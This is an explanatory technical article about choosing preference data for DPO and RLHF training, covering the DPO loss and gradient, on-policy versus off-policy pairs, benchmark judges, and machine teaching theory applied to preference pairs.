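# Choosing preference data suited to the model being trained

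## How preference training uses an example

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, and adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to write responses like the chosen ones. Either a person or another language model may judge which response is better. "Chosen" means only that a response was better than the other one in its pair. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, that both responses may be correct or both wrong, and a model can still learn from the comparison. Developers use comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good answer, let alone defining "good" in a formula.

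Preference pairs are expensive to collect, so developers often reuse existing collections for whichever model they are training. The results depend on the model. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on the same demonstrations, then trained both on the same collection of coding pairs with the same settings. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions, the Llama model's score fell from 55.0 to 45.1, while the Qwen model's score rose slightly, from 59.2 to 59.6. To explain the difference, one has to look at what training does with a single pair.

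### From demonstrations to comparisons

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, written $\pi(y \mid x)$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. This product is tiny for any response of ordinary length, so researchers work with its natural logarithm, the log-probability. A log-probability of −120 is normal for a paragraph of text.

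Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given responses. The loss for one example is $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, and lowering it makes that response more probable. The loss does not include a worse response for comparison. Consistent with this, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that fine-tuning models on chosen responses alone did little to make them rank chosen responses above rejected ones. SFT is still useful preparation for preference training. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) tried preference training without SFT, and their model had trouble with the basic format of a conversation. It scored 4.76 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades, compared with 7.00 when SFT came first.

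The older way of using comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Labelers first wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, for use in SFT. They then ranked model outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the researchers trained the language model on about 31,000 unlabeled prompts, using the reward model to score its answers.

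A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number $r(x,y)$ that stands in for human judgement. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. Reinforcement learning then looks for the model that maximizes

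$$\mathbb{E}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of it from the start of training. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far $\pi_\theta$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without this penalty, the model could start producing responses on which the reward model is no longer accurate.

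### The loss and gradient of DPO

RLHF requires a separate reward model and constant sampling during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, needs neither. The derivation is short. For any fixed reward function, the objective above has a known optimum:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big).$$

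Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The constant $Z(x)$ is impractical to compute because it is a sum over all possible responses. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards on the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ term cancels. The language model's own probabilities can therefore replace the reward model.

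Write $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The implicit reward margin of the pair is

$$m = \beta \left( \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right),$$

that is, how much more training has raised the chosen response than the rejected one, measured against the reference model and scaled by $\beta$. The DPO loss on the pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$, and its gradient is

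$$-\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\Big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big).$$

A training step moves against the gradient, so it pushes toward a higher probability for the chosen response and a lower one for the rejected response. The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ is the weight of the pair. When the margin is large and positive, the weight is close to zero and the pair has almost no further effect. If training on other pairs has moved the model the wrong way on this one, making the margin negative, the weight rises toward $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

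Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the value in *Zephyr*. Suppose also that the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −110, and that after some training the values are −118 and −113. The chosen response has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 3, so the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. The loss has fallen from 0.69 to about 0.47. The term $\sigma(-m)$ has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.38, so the pair still changes the model, but its full weight is now 0.038, roughly three quarters of the initial 0.05.

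At the first step, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair gets the same weight, $\beta/2$, whether or not the model already ranks the two responses correctly. Researchers have devised separate scores for how hard a pair is for a given model. Only the part in brackets differs between models at that point, because the same text produces different gradients in different models. A response that the model would almost never write can produce a damaging update. The loss also doesn't determine where the two probabilities end up. The margin would also be 0.5 if the chosen response's log-probability had fallen by 1 and the rejected one's by 6.

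The derivation leans on the Bradley–Terry assumption, which real preference data may not satisfy. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out the optimum without it, assuming instead that chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. The result is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

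Preference training raises the probability of the kinds of responses that are common among the chosen and rare among the rejected, whatever the reason for the difference. It therefore matters who wrote the responses, because if one model wrote most of the chosen ones and few of the rejected ones, training also reinforces that model's stylistic habits.

### Whose responses are in the pairs

An on-policy response is a sample from the model being trained or from a recent version of it. An off-policy response comes from any other source, usually another model. The terms come from reinforcement learning, where "policy" means the system that picks the actions. Lambert notes that in the original usage, on-policy data for an update must come from the most recent version of the policy, whereas people who work with preference data tend to accept anything from the current family of models.

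The early pipelines relied heavily on the trained model's own outputs. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, sampled four continuations at a time from a version of GPT-2 and asked people to pick the best. For summarization, they kept sampling from the model as it improved and retrained the reward model 19 times, because a reward model trained only on the starting model's text would later have to score rather different text. On Reddit posts, labelers preferred the resulting summarizer 71% of the time over one trained only on comparisons of the starting model's outputs. Fresh samples gave no advantage for continuing a text with positive sentiment, where labelers preferred each approach 50% of the time.

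Later projects varied how they collected and used comparisons. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) mixed summaries from the current model with some from the initial model, from baselines and from the original human-written references. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons used outputs of the SFT models, and some used outputs of models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta gathered over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, sampling from better versions of the model as they became available. A drawback was that as the responses improved, annotators more often found the two about equally good. For Llama 3, Meta trained reward models on all the preference data it had but used only the latest batches for DPO, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

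Few teams can afford such a process, and DPO made it easy to skip because it can run on any fixed file of pairs. Rafailov and colleagues describe the standard procedure as sampling both responses from the reference model, but add that in practice one would like to reuse public datasets. For their dialogue experiments, they used a public dataset whose responses came from an unknown language model, and first fine-tuned their own model on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch.

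*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), released later in 2023, was the dataset that did most to establish reuse. The researchers collected 63,967 prompts from six existing datasets and assembled a pool of 17 models, from GPT-4 down to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. Four models drawn at random from the pool answered each prompt, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. This produced 255,864 responses, enough for 340,025 pairs, without human labels. The researchers mixed models so that similar styles would appear at different levels of quality, which was meant to keep style from becoming a proxy for quality.

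Tunstall and colleagues soon showed that off-policy pairs can work. They used the dataset to train Mistral 7B, which was not among the 17 models that wrote its responses, so every response was off-policy. For each prompt, they used the response with the highest average score as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. After a few hours of training per run, their model, Zephyr, scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, ahead of the 6.86 scored by Llama2-Chat-70B, a model ten times its size.

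In 2025, Djuhera and colleagues compared five widely used open DPO datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, an independent reward model agreed with the marked preference in only 70–80% of pairs. Reward models make mistakes too, so a disagreement means a pair is doubtful, not necessarily wrong. Still, many pairs in these datasets are doubtful whichever model is being trained.

### Fitting a pair and absorbing it

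A model fits a preference pair when training lowers its loss on that pair. It absorbs the pair if training also improves how it ranks responses to new prompts and how it behaves on them.

The worked pair shows how much fitting an example can differ from improving the model. Its margin is positive, so it would usually be counted as learned. But the rejected response, with a log-probability of −113, is still about 150 times as probable as the chosen one, at −118. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish reward accuracy, which is based on whether the margin is positive, from ranking accuracy, which is based on whether the chosen response is more probable. In this example, the chosen response becomes more probable only when the margin passes 1.0, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.31.

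Even perfect training might leave the rejected response more probable than the chosen one. Chen and colleagues show that at the optimum, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's equals the reference model's ratio times $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$, where $\alpha$ is the share of raters who prefer the chosen response. For the pair above, the order flips at the optimum only if more than about 73% of raters favor the chosen response. Real training fell well short of the optimum. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested in 2024 ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly, and DPO rarely reversed a wrong ranking. However, they do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. A longer response is less probable because it has more tokens, and chosen responses tend to be longer.

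Accuracy on the training pairs is also a poor guide because the model can keep getting better or worse after accuracy reaches 100%. Zephyr reached 100% accuracy after one pass through the data but scored best on MT-Bench after three. When the SFT stage before DPO was longer, extra passes of DPO made the model worse.

One therefore has to test behavior on new prompts, and experiments on preference data often use two automatic benchmarks. In both, the model answers a fixed set of prompts and a language model compares each answer with a baseline model's answer. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, as both baseline and judge. Longer answers could easily inflate its raw win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own standard answers when told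 to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. To correct for this, they used a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the instruction and the difference in length. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% in the same test. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

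Arena-Hard uses more demanding prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 Chatbot Arena queries and kept 500 that scored well on qualities such as specificity and complexity. A judge such as GPT-4 Turbo first writes its own answer to each prompt, then compares the tested model's answer with one from an early GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It does this twice, with the order of the two answers swapped. Arena-Hard confidently separated the scores of 87.4% of pairs among 20 leading models of the time, compared with 22.6% for MT-Bench, so it is more useful for detecting the modest differences that a change of training data tends to produce.

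Both judges are language models, so a higher score means that a language model preferred the answers. This matters most when the judge is closely related to the model that annotated the training pairs, as when a model trains on GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback and GPT-4 Turbo then judges it in AlpacaEval 2. Part of any gain may come from a closer match to what GPT-4 models prefer. Tunstall and colleagues raise the same problem about their own results, noting that GPT-4 as a judge tends to favor models distilled from it, as well as verbose answers even when they may be wrong.

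## Machine teaching: choosing examples for a known learner

If the same preference pairs can help one model and harm another, the best pairs depend on the model. Machine teaching studies the general problem of choosing the best training set for a known learner and a known goal. The "teacher" is the person or program that picks the examples, and the "learner" is a model together with its training algorithm. The theory is older than DPO and mostly concerns small classifiers and regression models, for which one can often work out the best training set exactly.

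Machine teaching is the reverse of machine learning, in that it starts with the desired model and looks for training data that will produce it. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) explain in *An Overview of Machine Teaching* that a teacher who already has the answer often has no other way to pass it on. For example, a geologist teaches students to classify rocks by choosing which rocks to show them, because the ability can't be copied into their heads. An attacker who can't edit a company's spam filter may be able to send it emails that it will train on.

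A simple example is a learner that has to find a threshold between 0 and 1. Numbers below the threshold are labeled negative, the rest are labeled positive, and every label is correct. The learner may settle on any threshold that agrees with the examples. With $n$ random examples, the gap between the highest number labeled negative and the lowest labeled positive is on the order of $1/n$, so an error of 0.001 takes about 1,000 examples. An active learner, which chooses the numbers to be labeled, can use binary search. Each label halves the remaining interval, so about 10 queries are enough. A teacher who knows the threshold is 0.6 needs only two examples, such as 0.5995 labeled negative and 0.6005 labeled positive. Two examples closer to 0.6 would be enough for an error of one in a million.

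### Teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, introduced a general measure of how many examples a teacher needs. They call a rule that labels every possible instance as positive or negative a concept, and the set of rules under consideration a concept class, $C$. A teaching sequence for a concept $c$ is a list of labeled examples that agrees with $c$ and with no other concept in the class. If $\mathcal{T}(c)$ is the set of all such sequences, the teaching dimension of the class is

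$$\mathrm{TD}(C) = \max_{c \in C}\ \min_{T \in \mathcal{T}(c)} |T|.$$

The teaching dimension is the number of examples that an optimal teacher needs for the hardest concept in the class. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, illustrate it with the integers from 1 to 10 and thresholds from 1 to 11. To teach the threshold 9, the teacher shows that 8 is negative and 9 is positive. To teach the threshold 11, which makes every number negative, the teacher only needs to show that 10 is negative. The teaching dimension of the class is therefore 2.

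A teaching sequence has to work for every learner whose rule agrees with the examples, so the teacher doesn't need to know the learner's algorithm. Goldman and Kearns imposed this condition to rule out collusion. Without it, the teacher and learner could agree in advance that showing instance 17, with any label, means "the answer is concept 17".

This generality can require many examples. Suppose that one concept labels everything positive, and that for each instance there is another concept that labels only that instance negative. To teach the all-positive concept, the teacher has to show all $|C| - 1$ instances, because each example rules out only one alternative. This is the most that any class of that size can require. Without the all-positive concept, the teaching dimension falls to 1, since a single negative example identifies any of the others.

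The best examples can also be hard to find even when the teacher knows the answer. Each example eliminates some wrong concepts, and the teacher wants the smallest set of examples that eliminates them all. Goldman and Kearns show that finding that set is equivalent to the minimum set cover problem, which is computationally hard in general.

The classical definition fits modern training poorly. If thresholds can be any real number, no finite set of examples leaves only one possibility, so the teaching dimension is infinite. But a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, can learn the exact threshold from two points, one on each side and equally far from it. A teacher who knows how the algorithm picks one solution out of many can choose examples that lead it to the right one.

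### How the best set depends on the learner

Zhu and colleagues write the teacher's task as a two-level optimization problem:

$$\min_{D,\,\hat\theta}\ \mathrm{TeachingRisk}(\hat\theta) + c\,\mathrm{TeachingCost}(D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta = \mathrm{MachineLearning}(D).$$

Here $D$ is the training set, $\hat\theta$ is the model trained on it, and $c$ is the weight on the cost. In the basic version, the risk is the squared distance $\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2$ from the target parameters $\theta^*$, and the cost is the number of examples. The constraint is itself an optimization problem, because the learner typically minimizes its own loss on $D$. The teacher therefore can't judge a training set from the examples alone, since its value depends on the model the learner produces from it. Alternatively, the teacher can fix a budget and minimize the risk, which is closer to the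 situation of a developer who can afford 10,000 pairs.

In linear regression, the right teaching example depends on the learner. Suppose the target is the line $y = x$, and the teacher provides one correct example, $(x = 2, y = 2)$. Ordinary least squares learns a slope of exactly 1. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda\theta^2$ that pulls the slope $\theta$ toward zero, and with $\lambda = 1$ it learns a slope of 0.8. Zhu and colleagues show that the teacher can compensate by raising the label above its true value by $\lambda\theta^*/x$, where $\theta^*$ is the target slope. Here the increase is 0.5. From $(2, 2.5)$, ridge regression learns the correct slope of 1, while ordinary least squares learns 1.25.

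The number of examples needed also depends on the learner. Liu and Zhu found the smallest teaching sets for several linear models that minimize a loss plus a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$. For models without an offset term, ridge regression needs one example to learn the exact target parameters $\theta^*$. An SVM needs $\lambda\|\theta^*\|^2$ examples and logistic regression needs about $3.6\lambda\|\theta^*\|^2$, both rounded up. If $\lambda\|\theta^*\|^2 = 4$, the three models need 1, 4 and 15 examples. The penalty acts like a prior belief that the parameters are small, and a stronger penalty takes more evidence to overcome. But one example is enough for the SVM or logistic regression if the teacher cares only about the decision boundary, because many parameter settings produce the same boundary. Teaching a behavior can therefore take far fewer examples than teaching a particular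 set of parameters.

*Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) explicitly accounts for the learner's prior beliefs. In one example, a learner has to decide which of two bell curves, centered at −1/4 and 1/4, produces the data. The left curve is correct, but the learner initially considers both equally likely. The teacher may show any numbers between −1 and 1, with a penalty of $c$ for each. The best strategy is to show −1 repeatedly, $\log(1/c - 1)$ times, rounded to a whole number. That means two examples when $c = 0.1$ and none when $c = 0.5$, where the improvement isn't worth the penalty. If the learner instead started with odds of 9 to 1 against the left curve, the same calculation would give four examples when $c = 0.1$.

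Zhu also considers a learner that has trouble telling similar items apart. For the threshold task, the teacher would normally put the two examples as close together as possible. But if the effort of learning from them is $c$ divided by the distance between them, the best distance is $c$.

### Choosing the next example during training

So far the learner has received its whole training set at once and solved for the best parameters. Language models instead learn through a long series of small updates, and the effect of an example depends on the model's state when it arrives. *Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studies a teacher who picks a new example for every update.

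Let $w$ be the learner's current parameters, $w^*$ the target, $g$ the gradient of the loss on the chosen example, and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The update is $w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta g$. Expanding the squared distance to the target gives

$$\|w_{\text{new}} - w^*\|^2 = \|w - w^*\|^2 + \eta^2\|g\|^2 - 2\eta\langle w - w^*, g\rangle.$$

Liu and colleagues call $\|g\|^2$, the squared size of the gradient, the difficulty of the example. It depends on the learner's current parameters but not on the target. They call $\langle w - w^*, g\rangle$ the usefulness of the example, which is large when the update points toward the target. The best next example minimizes $\eta^2\|g\|^2 - 2\eta\langle w - w^*, g\rangle$.

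A learner with a single parameter $w$ predicts $wx$ for an input $x$ with label $y$. Its loss is $\frac{1}{2}(wx - y)^2$, which has gradient $(wx - y)x$. The learner starts at $w = 0$ and the target is $w^* = 1$, so the starting squared distance is 1. The examples $(3, 3)$ and $(5, 5)$ are equally correct because both lie on the target line.

| Example | Learning rate | Gradient | Difficulty term, $\eta^2 g^2$ | Usefulness term, $2\eta(w - w^*)g$ | New $w$ | New squared distance |
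|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 0.1 | −9 | 0.81 | 1.80 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| (5, 5) | 0.1 | −25 | 6.25 | 5.00 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| (3, 3) | 0.04 | −9 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| (5, 5) | 0.04 | −25 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.0 | 0 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, $(3, 3)$ takes the learner almost to the target, while $(5, 5)$ takes it past the target to a point further away than where it started. Each update on $(5, 5)$ multiplies the remaining error by $1 - \eta x^2 = -1.5$, so repeating the example moves the learner from one side of the target to the other in ever larger steps. With a learning rate of 0.04, the same example takes the learner exactly to the target and is the better choice.

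The formula also suggests an order for the examples. Difficulty matters more when the learning rate is high and early in training, when gradients tend to be large, so the best early examples are usually easy. Later, when gradients are small, harder examples that correct the remaining error work better. When Liu and colleagues taught a classifier to distinguish handwritten digits, their teacher chose easy images first and gradually moved to difficult ones. This resembles curriculum learning, in which people plan an easy-to-hard order in advance.

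To get within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the target, a learner needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ random examples but only $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ examples from an all-knowing teacher, as *Iterative Classroom Teaching* (2018) summarizes the result. This speedup requires a well-behaved loss and a teacher that can either construct suitable examples or draw on a pool that covers enough directions. Even then, picking the best example at each step may not produce the best sequence overall. With $n$ examples and $T$ steps, there are $n^T$ possible sequences, far too many to search.

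In experiments, linear models converged faster with teaching than with random examples. Teaching also did better than presenting the teacher's selected examples in random order, so part of the gain came from the order. Liu and colleagues then taught the final layer of an image-recognition network, again with a large speed-up. But they took the target parameters from networks they had already trained in the ordinary way. The experiment therefore shows how quickly a learner can reach a known solution, but is weaker evidence about how to choose data when the solution is unknown.

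A learner's updates can also depend on earlier examples. Zhou, Nelakurthi and He (2018), in *Unlearn What You Have Learned*, studied how to teach crowd workers, modeling them as gradient learners with fading memory. Each update combines the current gradient with a shrinking share of previous ones. Suppose the one-parameter learner above carries over half of its previous step. After $(3, 3)$ takes it to 0.9, a second copy of the same example takes it to 1.44, compared with 0.99 without the carry-over. Optimizers such as Adam, which is common in language model training, also carry over earlier gradients, so the value of a pair can depend on which pairs came just before it.

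### Teachers who know less about the learner

The theory so far assumes that the teacher understands the learner perfectly. In *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020) asked which mistakes about the learner matter most. Their learner keeps a score for each possible rule. Whenever a rule gets an example wrong, the learner multiplies that rule's score by $1 - r$, where $r$ is a kind of learning rate.

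If the teacher's estimates of the initial scores are up to 50% too high or too low, the learner's final error is at most three times what the teacher intended. Mistakes about $r$ can be far worse. However small the mistake, on some tasks the learner ends up with an error of at least one half, which is no better than guessing. Suppose the teacher believes that $r$ is 0.9 when it is really 0.5. After three examples, the teacher expects a wrong rule to have 0.1% of its original score, but it still has 12.5%, so the teacher stops too early. A teacher who underestimates $r$ provides more examples than necessary.

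The worst case is pessimistic, but Devidze and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations with 160 images of moths and butterflies. The failures came mainly from stopping at the wrong time, and less from misjudging which examples were useful. They suggest measuring the learner's actual progress and using it to decide when to stop. Other gaps in the teacher's knowledge did less harm. Teachers still did well when they had labels for only a random subset of the images, or a slightly wrong picture of the features the learner used.

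Teaching is harder when the teacher doesn't know what kinds of rules the learner considers. Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching a black-box learner*, show that a teacher who can't interact with such a learner can do no better than provide random examples. Examples near the true boundary aren't necessarily useful for every learner, because different learners can have different boundary examples.

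A learner has to separate three positive examples, (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 1), from three negative ones, which are the same points with minus signs, by putting a threshold on a single coordinate. If it uses the first coordinate, (1, 2, 3) and its negative are enough, because they are the closest to zero on either side. If it uses the second coordinate, those two examples would let it put the threshold at 1.5 and get (2, 1, 3) wrong. Each coordinate requires a different pair of examples, so a teacher who doesn't know which coordinate the learner uses has to show all six.

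Quizzing the learner helps the teacher a great deal. In the method of Dasgupta and colleagues, the teacher repeatedly tests the current model on every available instance and raises the weight of those the model gets wrong, so the instances it keeps getting wrong are the most likely to become teaching examples. If the ideal set for this learner has $t$ examples, the method needs on the order of $t \cdot \log|X| \cdot \log|H|$ examples, where $|X|$ is the number of instances and $|H|$ the number of rules that the learner considers. The method requires so much testing that it suits machines better than people, and the teacher needs the correct answer to every quiz question.

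In *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017) consider a teacher who can't see the learner's parameters and represents examples differently from the learner. The teacher gives the learner exams, uses the answers to build a virtual copy of it, and chooses examples for the copy. If the learner is linear and returns numerical predictions, the teacher can build an exact copy by asking as many questions as the teacher's representation has dimensions. If the learner returns only yes or no, the copy is approximate.

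Sometimes the teacher can manage without a copy. For a convex loss $\ell$, *Iterative Machine Teaching* gives the bound

$$\langle w - w^*, g\rangle \ \ge\ \ell(w) - \ell(w^*).$$

So an example is sure to be useful if the current model has a much higher loss on it than the target model does. The teacher needs only the two models' predictions to calculate the right-hand side. However, the bound can be loose, and Liu and colleagues suspect this is why the method performed poorly with SVMs in one of their experiments.

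Some learners can't or won't copy what the teacher shows them. In *Learner-aware Teaching*, Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) simulated learners that watched demonstrations in a grid world, inferred which objects were valuable, and then planned their own behavior. Stars were worth 1.0, plus signs 0.9 and dots 0.2. Some learners also preferred to avoid certain places, and one avoided certain cells close to the stars. When the teacher demonstrated the best possible behavior, which was going to a star, this learner earned an average reward of only 0.01. It earned 7.20 when the teacher demonstrated behavior compatible with its preferences. A learner without such preferences earned almost the same reward under the two kinds of teaching, 7.99 and 8.00.

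When the teacher didn't know the learner's preferences, it needed feedback. It watched how the learner responded, adjusted the demonstrations over several rounds, and came close to the result it could have achieved by knowing the preferences from the start. The grid world is very different from text, but the chosen response in a preference pair is also a kind of demonstration. An excellent response may be of little use to a model that can't yet produce anything like it.

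Someone who publishes a preference dataset for general use must also serve many different learners with the same examples. *Iterative Classroom Teaching* studies a teacher who must show the same examples to a whole class. It describes earlier work that chose a minimal set of examples with the worst-off learner in mind and also considered dividing the class into groups. A developer training a single model can avoid this compromise.

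### Which assumptions fail for preference pairs

In preference training, nobody knows the target parameters $w^*$. A developer may be able to recognize good answers, but can't write down the billions of numbers that would make a model produce them, and so can't calculate the usefulness term. Even if $w^*$ were known, distance from it wouldn't reliably measure how well a model behaves, because neural networks with very different parameters can behave identically.

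A measure of performance can replace the target. Zhu and colleagues note that the teaching risk can be the learner's error on an evaluation set. *Iterative Teaching by Data Hallucination* (2022) likewise treats better generalization as the goal when the learner is a neural network whose ideal parameters are unknown. For preference training, the risk could be the rate at which a model loses comparisons on new prompts. But this would select examples that train the model to produce whatever the judge of those comparisons prefers, even when the judge is wrong.

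Cao and Tsang (2021), in *Distribution Matching for Machine Teaching*, also regard parameter distance as unworkable for very large networks and for learners whose parameters are hidden. They instead look for a small set that resembles the full dataset, which makes sense if the full dataset would teach the right thing. But in several popular preference datasets, a fifth or more of the pairs have doubtful labels, and a small set that closely resembled one of these datasets would contain the same share of doubtful pairs.

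Language models are also too large for researchers to calculate the best training set directly. They can do this for ridge regression because they have a formula for what it learns from any data. For a language model, the only exact way to evaluate a candidate set is to train on it, and the number of ways to choose 1,000 pairs from 60,000 has more than 2,000 digits. Choosing one pair at a time avoids this search but requires a gradient for every candidate at every step. The mathematical guarantees mostly assume linear models and convex losses, so they don't apply to language models either.

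Finally, the labels are noisy, and each error matters more as a developer shrinks the dataset. The threshold example depends on perfect labels. Suppose the teacher shows 0.5995 and 0.6005 but labels both negative by mistake. The learner then knows only that the threshold is above 0.6005, and could place it anywhere up to 1. With a random sample of 1,000 examples, a learner that tolerates some errors could use the other labels to correct for a single wrong one, but a set of two has too few labels for that.

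Wrong labels can also mislead a teacher who looks only at difficulty. For the earlier learner at $w = 0$ with the target $w^* = 1$, the correct example $(3, 3)$ and the mislabeled example $(3, -3)$ have gradients of −9 and 9, so both have a difficulty of 81. But their usefulness is 9 and −9, because the correct example moves the learner toward the target and the mislabeled one moves it away. When the learner reaches $w = 0.9$, the difficulty of the correct example has fallen to 0.81 and that of the mislabeled one has risen to about 292, so a teacher who picks the harder example would pick the mislabeled one.

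You can't tell the difference from the learner's own loss or gradient on an example, because neither depends on the target. Self-paced learning uses the learner's current loss to choose training examples, so this is a risk if its rule favors examples with a high loss. Estimating usefulness requires outside evidence of what the model should do, such as a validation set. Influence functions are a practical way to use a validation set, because they estimate how training on an example would change performance on it.

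## What goes wrong when the responses are unlikely for the model

Nobody knows the target parameters, but a developer can easily measure how likely a model is to write the responses in a pair. Datasets from other models often contain responses that the model being trained is very unlikely to write. DPO can reduce its loss on such a pair to almost zero while the chosen response remains very unlikely, and it can make the model's other responses worse.

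### Fitting a pair that stays out of reach

Suppose a chosen response is 200 tokens long and has a log-probability of −800 under the reference model. That is an average of −4 per token, or a typical token probability of about 2%. The model's own responses to the same prompt might average −0.7 per token, or 50%, for a total of −140 at the same length. If training raises the chosen response from −800 to −700 and leaves the rejected one unchanged, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 10. The loss has fallen from 0.69 to about 0.00005, and the pair's weight in the gradient is about 1/11,000 of its initial value. But −700 is still only −3.5 per token, or a typical probability of 3%, so the model will practically never write anything like this response.

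The comparison with the model's own responses matters more than the raw log-probability, since −700 would be ordinary for a response of 1,000 tokens.

Because the margin is relative, a gain of 100 adds the same amount to it from any starting point. A smaller $\beta$ allows more change before $\sigma(-m)$ becomes small. With $\beta = 0.01$, the same gain produces a margin of 1, and $\sigma(-m)$ is still more than half its initial value. However, a smaller $\beta$ also weakens the KL penalty, and the response would still need a gain of 660 to reach −140.

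In *P²-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) train models that answer questions about images. They make the stronger claim that DPO's gradient vanishes if the reference model would almost never write the chosen response. They reason that as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ approaches zero, the chosen response's share of the margin $m$, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, goes to infinity, so the weight $\sigma(-m)$ goes to zero.

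$\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are equal when training starts, so even a pair with a response at a log-probability of −800 starts with the same weight as every other pair. The argument instead holds $\pi_\theta$ fixed while $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ shrinks. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight $\sigma(-m)$ falls from ½ to 0.27 once the response's log-probability has risen by 10, and to 0.007 once it has risen by 50. The weight therefore vanishes as a result of training, and it would vanish just as quickly for a likely response whose log-probability rose by the same amount.

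The first updates on an unlikely response may even be unusually large. A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. When training raises a token's probability $p$, the gradient on its logit is proportional to $1 - p$, which is 0.98 for a token with a probability of 2% and 0.5 for one with a probability of 50%.

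Zhang and colleagues also argue that DPO can't teach a response to which the reference model gives zero probability. The formula does imply this, but softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Their advice to train on the model's own responses may still be sound, because a preference pair can stop influencing training long before its unlikely response becomes likely.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

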